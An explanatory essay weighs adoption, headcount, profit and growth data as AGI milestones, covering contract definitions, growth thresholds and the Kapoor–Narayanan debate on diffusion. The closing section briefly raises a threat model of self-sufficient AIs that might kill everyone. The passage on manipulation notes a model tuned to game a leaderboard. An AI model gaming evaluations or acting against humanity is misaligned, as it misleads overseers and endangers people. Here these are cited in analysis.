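# Can adoption and headcount data serve as a usable AGI milestone?

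## What an AGI milestone is for, and what would make one usable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work or, by some definitions, most economically valuable work. Several companies say they intend to build it, and investors, governments and forecasters want to know when one of them succeeds. An AGI milestone is meant to show when that has happened. It is a stated condition that people can check and date, and that somebody intends to act on or forecast. Most proposed milestones test what an AI system can do, but others use economic data, such as how many firms use AI, how many workers it replaces, or how fast output per hour grows.

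Much of the appeal of the economic proposals comes from a dispute that better AI has not settled. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. AI had helped to solve dozens of other open problems in the preceding months. Only a few years earlier, djbinder (2026) recalled in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, people were mocking such models for failing at multiplication.

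Results like these do not settle whether AGI exists, because people mean different things by the term. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, whom the magazine interviewed, rejected Brockman's claim because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge a model against. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test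 exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

Governments do not rule on whether a system is AGI. The US review of Astra was voluntary and explicitly not a preclearance, and Europe has no check before release, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Some people would therefore judge AGI by its effect on the economy. *Economic Turing Test*, a short set of notes on the idea, argues that AGI has too many competing definitions, so it is better to ask whether AI is transforming the economy, which can at least be measured. How well it can be measured depends on what the measurement is for.

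### The terms

*AGI* describes what a system can do, while *transformative AI* describes a system's effects, specifically a change in the economy or society comparable to the industrial revolution. A system could be one without being the other. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives the example of an AI that excels at scientific research but is poor at most other jobs, which might transform the world without being general. An AGI that never left the lab that built it, or that cost more to run than the people it could replace, would transform very little. Todd also notes as a drawback that the term "transformative AI" gives no hint of which systems will turn out to be transformative.

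A similar gap separates *capability*, what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task, from *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and households. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, built a framework on this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models largely drafted under their direction. The framework distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. Under this framework, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

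*General-purpose technologies* tend to spread slowly. Most industries use them, but they bring benefits only with further inventions and reorganization. Electricity is the standard example. Many economists expect AI to be a general-purpose technology too, so debates about AI often cite the history of electric motors.

Two measures of productivity also need defining. *Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. Suppose a firm's staff work 10,000 hours and produce goods worth $1,000,000, or $100 an hour. A year later, at the same prices and with the same hours, they produce $1,060,000. Labor productivity has risen by 6%, to $106 an hour. But the firm has also increased its stock of machines and computers by 12%. If labor has a weight of two-thirds in production and capital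 one-third, a common rule of thumb, then:

TFP growth = 6% − (2/3 × 0%) − (1/3 × 12%) = 2%

Four of the six points came from having more equipment. The remaining two are a residual whose source can't be determined from the arithmetic. Better software, a better manager or an error in the price index could account for them.

### Three uses of a milestone

Forecasters want a milestone so that they can decide whose predictions were right. Platforms such as Metaculus, which pool many people's predictions, have to define the arrival of AGI by criteria that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and so probably makes the forecasts earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. A narrow question can still be a good one if nobody mistakes it for the broad one. Delay does limited harm here, since a deciding statistic that comes out a year late only makes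 forecasters wait a year.

Contracts and policies demand more of a milestone, because money or legal powers change hands on the date it is reached. The best-known case is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing its models up to, but not including, AGI. A later contract reportedly defined AGI by a level of profit (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). By September 2026 that use had lapsed. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

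The right trigger for public policy depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Policies on jobs, education and retraining can follow observed displacement, wages and productivity. This is the most promising role for economic data, but the same researchers warn that unemployment insurance and retraining programs take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments that wait for displacement before starting will be too late. They are also wary of automatic "trip wires", since AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks designed to last, and none of those events changed policy much on its own. They recommend a weaker trigger that requires officials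 to reassess their plans but doesn't fix the response in advance.

The remaining use is warning, which requires a measure that changes early enough for people to prepare. If preparation takes five years, even an accurate signal that comes two years ahead is three years late.

Electrification shows that a measure can suit one of these uses but not another. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. If two factory owners had bet at the start of that period on whether electricity would transform manufacturing, they could eventually have used the productivity figures to settle the bet correctly. But a town that waited for the same figures before training electricians would have waited decades.

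AI may well spread faster. Sarma and colleagues note that companies can distribute software almost instantly, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. But a shorter lag would not make productivity statistics useful as a warning. If transformation follows capability within months, the statistics will still come out afterward, and people will have had less time to notice other signs.

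Capability tests give an earlier signal than adoption and headcount data, which measure effects on jobs directly, but they predict those effects poorly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* finds benchmarks to be a poor leading indicator of automation, because a test that a computer can score quickly has to use clean, closed-ended tasks, and most jobs are messier. High scores have coexisted with muted economic effects.

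### Six tests

A usable milestone has to pass six tests, though how strictly depends on the use.

The first is *validity*, meaning that the measure should move because of what AI can do. Economic measures have difficulty here because an ability's economic effect depends on much else. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organization that evaluates AI models, says that AGI may or may not cause mass unemployment, depending on adoption rates, the speed of progress and regulatory barriers. Two countries with access to the same model could therefore report very different headcounts. Benchmarks have validity problems too. A model may do well on a reasoning test because it has learned the test's format, or because the questions were in its training data.

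*Observability* means that someone can collect the number. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that the national accounts were easier to compile when most output consisted of crops and manufactured goods, and that intangible capital such as software and know-how is hard to measure in them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project that follows possible signs of an AI-driven transformation, has the same problem. One sign on its list is productivity growth that the standard accounts miss, and regularly updated estimates of it are hard to find. Another is the ratio of capital to output, which might rise at first as firms accumulate equipment and later fall as each unit of equipment produces more. Statistics offices can observe that ratio, but nobody could set a threshold on it without knowing which phase the economy was in.

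*Timeliness* covers both how long the data take to be published and how far ahead they come of the event that people care about. Ordinary reporting cycles are slow relative to the pace of AI. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and the annual International AI Safety Report needed two interim updates that year.

*Attribution* is easy to confuse with validity. A valid measure responds to AI in general, but a particular change in it may have another cause. Employment, for example, can fall because AI replaces workers or because interest rates rise. To count a fall toward a milestone, someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI, and two competent economists may well reach different estimates.

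A *stable definition* means the same thing when someone checks it as when someone wrote it. The podcaster Lex Fridman once asked Huang when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. Huang said it already could, then added that Fridman "didn't say forever". The question hadn't specified how long the company had to keep that value. Wording can matter a lot even when everyone answers in good faith. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Part of that gap may reflect real expectations about slow deployment, but Sarma and colleagues list it among the framing effects that make such surveys hard to interpret.

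The last test is *resistance to manipulation*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In 2025, for example, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular chatbot ranking and released a substantially different version to the public. A national employment count is harder to manipulate because no single company controls it. One firm's profits are easier to manipulate because its managers choose when to invest and when to book revenue. Survey answers fall somewhere between the two, because a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to say that it uses AI, or to blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

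The importance of each test varies across the three uses. A forecaster can accept a late number but not an ambiguous one. The parties to a contract need protection from each other, so stability and resistance to manipulation matter most to them. Someone who wants a warning should accept a rough measure if it is early.

### Two ways to be wrong

A milestone gives a *false positive* when it registers a crossing that has not happened, and a *false negative* when it has not yet registered one that has. A headcount measure could give a false positive during a recession if employers blame AI for their cuts. An adoption rate could give one if many firms tell a survey they use AI because their office software now includes a chatbot.

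Mathematics in 2026 is an example of how a false negative could arise. In October, OpenAI released a batch of 372 AI-written papers. When readers asked what the results were good for, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) answered in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications. He did not expect one of the headline results, a slightly faster algorithm for a standard calculation in signal processing, to be used any time soon, but he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove practical once people understood them. Success in one field does not amount to AGI. But an enormous gain in ability had left no trace that an employment survey or a productivity series could detect, and a gain in a broader set of abilities could also go unrecorded until firms used it.

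If AGI already exists but productivity stays flat, a productivity milestone gives a false negative if it is meant to detect AGI, but a correct result if it is meant to detect transformative AI, because the transformation has not happened. Some of the disagreement over economic milestones comes from people judging the same data against different targets.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. In a forecasting contest they are about equally bad, since either way the wrong person wins. For a government preparing for dangerous capabilities, a false negative could mean that it has no safeguards when it needs them. A false positive does harm too, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this harm is easy to overlook: premature rules can favor large incumbents over new firms and discourage research, and nobody can count the research that never happens. Lowering a threshold makes a milestone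 trigger sooner and more often, which reduces false negatives but increases false positives. That helps only if the measure responds to AI. If a headcount series mostly follows the business cycle, a lower threshold would just detect milder recessions.

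## Definitions of AGI by work, profit and economic growth

Economic definitions of AGI are almost as old as the term. METR cites Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, under which AGI systems would be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later proposals try to measure the economic part by the number of jobs AI can do, the profit it can earn, or the growth of the economy that uses it.

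### Work

In 2005 the leading AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". A program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal and shows that Nilsson had in mind the job classifications of America's Job Bank. It treats a better-known test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home, as a special case of Nilsson's.

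Nilsson does not specify what fraction of jobs machines must be able to do to count as human-level AI. OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, sets a loose threshold, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers less work than Nilsson's full list, but it requires machines to outperform humans rather than do the work "acceptably". A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional and costs almost nothing could pass Nilsson's test for translators and fail OpenAI's.

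The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks, hours or pay, and it doesn't exclude physical work. METR's working definition does exclude physical work, but requires expert-level performance across the vast majority of the remaining work, including complex projects that take months. Being unable to repair a roof would therefore count against a system under the charter's definition but not under METR's.

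Counting tasks gives different results from counting jobs. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested a threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, one of several thresholds collected in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. If every job consisted of ten equal tasks, an AI at Khosla's threshold could do at least 64% of all tasks (0.8 × 0.8). Yet it might be unable to do any job from start to finish, and Nilsson's fraction would then still be zero. Adding up tasks may also miss part of the work. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, argues that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks because they require initiative, dealing with other people and adjusting to change.

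Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed testing whether AI can do whole jobs. *Economic Turing Test* describes an employer who contracts an agent to do a particular job for one or three months and learns at the end that the agent was a machine. The description gives no pass mark for a single job, so presumably the employer's satisfaction decides. Under this test, transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. To check this, someone would draw up a representative basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries. Lenny's Newsletter, which published an interview with Mann, presents the test as a way to recognize AGI, although Mann prefers the term "transformative AI".

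Weighting jobs by pay can give a very different result from counting workers. Suppose an economy has 20 analysts who earn $120,000 each and 80 cleaners and carers who earn $30,000 each. Each group earns $2.4 million in total. An AI that could do only the analysts' job would cover 20% of the workers but 50% of the pay, enough to meet Mann's threshold. Critics object that the weighting favors white-collar work, where AI has advanced fastest. The trial adds to this bias, since an AI can pass as human in a job done by email but not in one that involves lifting a patient out of bed.

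Even so, a trial lasting months is much closer to real employment than a benchmark is, and the weights are easy to obtain because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages for hundreds of occupations. The expensive part would be placing agents with enough employers in enough of those occupations. Critics also call the 50% threshold arbitrary. Mann replies that the exact figure matters less than whether AI is causing huge economic growth and social change. That is reasonable in conversation, but settling a bet on the date would require the exact figure.

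### Which year's work?

Automation changes the denominator of all these fractions. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of what those people did, but farm machines still don't outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because the workers moved to other jobs and farming shrank to a small part of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem against Khosla's 80%. They point out that the set of tasks humans do changes with automation, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800.

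The share of work that machines can do may differ greatly depending on which jobs are counted. In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers earn equal pay, 60 on farms and 40 elsewhere. Engineers build machines that do 54 of the farm jobs, and the 54 displaced workers find new work that no machine can do, for instance in hospitals and offices. Machines can now do 54% of the original work, which is "most", but none of the work that people currently do, because everyone whose job a machine could do has already moved.

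Applied to AI, a fixed list would use the tasks and pay of, say, 2026 to measure how much of that work AI can do at each later date. The share rises as AI improves, and people in 2026 care how much of the work they know AI could take over. But the list becomes outdated. If firms automated half of 2026's tasks over fifty years with gradually better software, the share would reach 50% without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived. A time limit would help, because automating half of those tasks by 2036 would be a very different event from doing so by 2076.

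If the list of work changes over time, the definition can become harder to meet as AI advances. For example, if AI did all remote office work at very low cost, paid human work would consist largely of nursing, building, cooking and other manual work. AI would then not outperform humans at most of the work people do, even though it had taken over every office job that existed a few years earlier.

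Mann's test has a version of this problem if the pay weights are kept up to date. In the example above, suppose that competition from AI cuts the analysts' pay to $60,000. They now earn $1.2 million of the $3.6 million total. The AI can still do their whole job, but its score has fallen from 50% to 33%, so competition from AI has pushed the economy back below the threshold.

Another definition counts machines' work along with people's. Under this definition, AI does most economically valuable work when, after the economy has adjusted, more than half of national income goes to AI and much less than half goes to labor. But this values automated work at its new price, which may be very low. Farm machinery, for example, accounts for a tiny share of today's economy, which could wrongly suggest that the invention hardly mattered. Very cheap AI could likewise do an enormous amount of work for a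 small share of income.

The fixed list is the best of these choices for a milestone, provided that the tasks, pay weights and time limit are published in advance. On the other lists, a system's score can fall just because the economy has adapted to the system. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which list to use, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same AI meets the definition in the same year.

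### Profit

That vagueness mattered once money depended on the definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses the companies' announcements to trace the best-known case, a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the partnership covered only what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to delay the declaration.

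OpenAI and Microsoft made the definition more concrete in an unpublished 2023 agreement, whose terms The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024. Under those terms, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits it owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The figure came from OpenAI's cap on what early investors could earn and had no particular connection with what an AI system could do.

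In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and its cloud service Azure remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's API until then. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The passages that Willison quotes from the announcement contain no criterion for the panel to apply. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed.

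Two months later, on 27 April 2026, new terms took effect that did not depend on AGI. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and the technology site The Verge concluded the same. Five months later, Brockman said that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger attached, which fits that reading. Calendar dates and a payment cap now set the limits that the AGI clause once set, and no panel is needed to verify a date.

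The reported profit test was also ambiguous, because it required the *ability* to generate $100 billion. If OpenAI had to earn the money first, its accounts could show whether it had met the test, though perhaps years after the systems existed. If it only had to show that its systems could earn the money, the test depended on a sales forecast, and one party would benefit from an optimistic forecast while the other would benefit from a pessimistic one.

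Profit is also a poor proxy for ability on either reading, because it depends on competition as much as on the product. Suppose an AI costs $200 billion a year to run and can do work for which customers now pay $1 trillion a year in wages. A company with no rivals might charge $900 billion and make $700 billion in profit. If two rivals release equally good models, the price may fall close to $200 billion. Customers would then keep most of the gain, and the company would make almost no profit, so an AI that passed the test before would now fail it.

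Spending on future models also distorts profit as a measure. The more a company spends on training its next models, the less profit it reports, however capable its current ones are, so it could reach the $100 billion sooner by training less. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on computing would rise more than sevenfold by 2029, from $5.4 billion in 2024.

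A profit threshold can also give false positives. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, the oil company Saudi Aramco made about $20 billion more than the clause's figure in 2024 alone, and Apple's profit fell only about $3 billion short of it. The clause reportedly set a lifetime total, so a company with a popular but limited AI product could eventually reach it by selling subscriptions.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a much smaller test in 2023, which is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. The test measures what one system does with a known sum, so a company's research budget doesn't affect the result, but luck does. A fair bet that multiplies the stake by ten wins one time in ten, so if a thousand agents each placed one, about a hundred would pass without any business sense. The test would therefore need many trials, with the failures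 counted.

### Growth

Definitions by growth concern the whole economy rather than individual companies or jobs. The idea goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately allowed for systems that lack many human abilities, and he specified no growth rate or time limit. In their draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe his definition as requiring the change to happen much faster than those revolutions did, which makes it considerably stricter.

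*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and existential risk, defines transformative AI differently, as unaided machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people and so would fully automate human labor *if implemented*. Under that definition, transformative AI is harder to reach than AGI and could exist before anyone had used it. Under Karnofsky's, it could arrive without AGI, but a transformation would have to occur. A forecast about "transformative AI" means little unless its author specifies the definition.

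In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to reduce the ambiguity by distinguishing three levels of change. *Narrowly transformative AI* could lead to practically irreversible change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. *Transformative AI* could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One key sign would be a pervasive rise in economic productivity. *Radically transformative AI* could bring change on the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which makes it the closest of the three to Karnofsky's definition.

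Karnofsky would therefore probably not call an AI as important as electricity transformative, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would. Their definitions also refer to a technology's *potential* to cause such change. That is sensible for policymakers trying to look ahead, but nobody can measure potential with a productivity series, which records only change that has already happened.

At an investors' meeting in early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said we can say AGI has arrived when the developed world is growing at 10%, a rate he thought might have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution. GeekWire (2025), which reported the talk, compared this with US growth of 2.8% in 2024. An economy doubles in about 25 years at 2.8% a year, and in a little over seven at 10%.

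Nadella did not say how many years the growth had to last, or how anyone would know that AI had caused it. METR's retelling also changes the region, describing the threshold as 10% growth in *world* GDP. Mann gives the same figure as a second sign of transformative AI, against about 3% now. The two versions could be met at different times, since rich countries might reach 10% before the world as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' draft mentions a higher threshold of 30% a year, which comes from work at Open Philanthropy on explosive growth and is about ten times the average rate of the industrial age. At 30%, the economy would double in under three years.

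In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the same three economists later defined transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical averages (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025, as summarized by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The growth might come from radically new goods and processes, a sudden abundance of cognitive labor, or new kinds of organization.

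TFP and GDP thresholds can disagree. Using the earlier weights of two-thirds for labor and one-third for capital, and assuming hours worked stay the same, a boom in data centers and robots that increases the capital stock by 24% in a year adds 8 percentage points to growth. If TFP also grows by 2%, output grows by 10%, which reaches Nadella's threshold. But if TFP growth has historically averaged 1%, it has only doubled, well short of the economists' minimum of three times the average. In another year, TFP might grow by 4% and capital by 6%. TFP growth would then be within the economists' range of three to five times the average, but output would grow by only 6% and miss Nadella's threshold.

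The TFP threshold is closer to what most people mean by a technological transformation, because a country can't reach it just by buying more machines. But "at least three to five times" the average is a range, and a milestone needs a single number. The threshold also depends on which country and period the average comes from. An average of 1% a year puts it at 3% to 5%, while an average of 0.5% from a slow period puts it at 1.5% to 2.5%.

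All these growth thresholds require gains well beyond those that mainstream studies predict. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani that AI would add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, and says that several other studies found effects of similar size. Added to the 2.8% US growth of 2024, that would make 4.3%. An economist would regard this as an extraordinary success for any technology, but it is less than half of what Nadella asked for. Even if the whole gain counted as TFP growth, an economy where TFP grows 1% a year on average would reach only 2.5%.

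In their draft, the economists say that no indicator need have a sharp threshold, and they recommend following several together, including wages, labor's share of income and interest rates. They have also defined transformative AI by ability when that suited their purpose. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reports that for a conference in September 2025 they asked other economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. The contributors then had to work out how such systems would affect the economy, which would make no sense if the definition already included the economic effect.

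The table compares the proposals. An AI can pass a test of *ability*, but not a test of *use*, before any firm has put it to work.

| Proposal | Quantity | Threshold | Data source | Ability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Jobs that machines can do acceptably | All ordinary human jobs; the fraction shows progress | A list of job classifications, plus tests of each job | Ability |
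| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Economically valuable work at which AI outperforms people | "Most" | None named | Ability |
| Khosla's 80% | Tasks within jobs | 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | Task lists for occupations, plus tests | Ability |
| Mann's economic Turing test | Jobs weighted by pay | 50% | Trial contracts for a basket of jobs, plus wage data | Ability, shown in real work |
| Microsoft–OpenAI clause (2023 terms, as reported) | Total profit that OpenAI's systems can generate | About $100 billion | OpenAI's accounts or forecasts | Ability in its wording; use if OpenAI must earn the money first |
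| Suleyman's test (2023) | Money that an AI makes from $100,000 | $1 million within a few months | Trials with real money | Ability |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI (2016) | Scale of the change in society | At least that of the agricultural or industrial revolution | None named; a historical judgment | Use |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels (2019) | Breadth and irreversibility of change | Three levels, without numbers | Productivity data as one sign | Potential, with use as the evidence |
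| Open Philanthropy's explosive growth | Growth of real output | 30% a year | National accounts | Use |
| Nadella's benchmark (2025) | Growth of the developed world's economy | 10% a year | National accounts | Use |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) | TFP growth | At least 3 to 5 times historical averages | Output, hours and capital in the national accounts | Use |

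## Is economic impact a fair test of what an AI system can do?

An employment count or a growth rate can show that AGI has arrived only if an AI system's abilities reliably produce economic effects. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that they don't. They made their case in 2025 in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay for their newsletter, after some commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. The argument has four steps:

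1. AI affects the economy only with the help of other changes, such as useful products, trained staff, reorganized firms and laws that permit its use.
2. Whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work is therefore a fact about the world, and nobody can establish it by testing a system in a laboratory.
3. The other changes take decades, as they did for electricity and computers.
4. People can therefore confirm an impact-based milestone only in retrospect, when it no longer helps them decide what to do.

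Kapoor and Narayanan call the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter "potentially very useful" for their own work on AI's effects on society, because AI that met it would unquestionably matter. But they reject AGI as a milestone under any definition, including those based on benchmarks, which they think encourage developers to build systems that score well without being useful. Their argument therefore doesn't support using benchmarks instead of employment figures. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important, unlike the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and which changed world politics at once.

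### Ability and permission

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is medical research. Part of a medical researcher's job is to run large experiments on people. If society never lets AI do that on its own, AI can't do the job, whatever its abilities. They call it a "category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. They later wrote an essay for Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. That essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, gives Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment".

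A critic can reply that being forbidden to do a job is different from being unable to do it. A surgeon who moves to a country that doesn't recognize her license is as skilled as she was before. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that people know about her skill only because she has operated on real patients, and that nobody can simulate a messy workplace well enough to provide the same evidence about AI.

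That is a good objection to laboratory tests, but they go further and say that until AI has spread everywhere, we won't know whether it could automate real work. Driverless taxis suggest otherwise. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology, but will need years to make most taxis driverless because factories and regulatory approvals take time. A limited service was enough to show that the cars could drive, long before they could much affect the number of taxi drivers nationwide. Field trials in other jobs could likewise show what AI can do before it changes the economy.

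In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage of a technology's progress its own measure. Benchmarks measure models, and "uplift studies", which compare people's work with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption. Economic indicators measure only the last stage, when organizations and institutions adapt. Under this scheme, a productivity series is a poor test of a model, though it is a fair test of adaptation.

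### Would more capable AI spread faster?

The claim that diffusion takes decades rests on evidence from past technologies, and AI may differ from them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic account of Kapoor and Narayanan's view, raises two possible objections. Firms had to reorganize work around earlier machines, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to existing work. And even if most firms hesitated, a few startups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI early and outcompete the rest.

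In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a stronger version of the case, calling slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack important abilities. He borrowed Steven Byrnes's analogy that skilled immigrants join a new economy immediately and AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thought AGI would be even easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and an employer could copy a proven model instead of risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would willingly spend trillions on such a system. Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too small, and inferred that their models were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

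If Patel is right, economic impact is a good test of ability, because AI that could learn a job the way people do would soon show up in economic data.

One answer is that employers already know how to deal with people. In a reply to Patel, daveshap argues that before a firm can use an autonomous agent, it has to decide what the agent may access, who is liable for the agent's mistakes, and how to meet its own security obligations. Most organizations lack the systems to manage a non-human identity with access to sensitive data. An agent with the wrong permissions could in theory read every email on a company's server. Immigrants don't always integrate immediately either. A foreign doctor, for example, may need years to requalify.

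Narayanan gave another answer in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested models three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, so somebody would have to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these two cases.

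This answer concedes part of Patel's point. Narayanan himself says that a competent worker is reliable, so Patel could count unreliability as a missing ability, where Narayanan counts it as a barrier to diffusion. Questions of access and liability are different, because they would remain even if the agent never made a mistake.

The two sides are closer on AI that matches people. The joint essay in Asterisk defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade, the effects would not be normal. But they don't expect a laboratory to build it, because they think it would first need long experience of the real world. On either view, sudden, economy-wide automation would be strong evidence of such a system. The absence of such automation is harder to interpret,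 since AI that falls short of strong AGI could still be very capable and spread slowly.

An impact-based milestone can settle a bet even if diffusion is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to treating a threshold as a reason to act the day it is crossed. They support early-warning systems for self-improving AI, and they are working with the *AI 2027* team on metrics that would show which group's forecast is coming true.

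### An industry that automates itself

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, agrees that AGI is a poor milestone but thinks a better one can depend on deployment. In January 2026 Cotra proposed forecasting the arrival of "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories, mines and robots that sustain them. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. An AI that could run the power grid might fail this test if it had never been given the robots to do it.

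Cotra calls that dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves once AI can handle every part of its own production, because that would be faster and cheaper. Their industry is not a highly regulated, consumer-facing one, and its culture favors new technology. An AI company could also try to take over the work of a supplier that automated too slowly. She doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that anyone who disagrees with her about this expects a different future, whereas disagreements about AGI may only reflect different uses of the word. The milestone also matters to the danger she studies, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves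 too.

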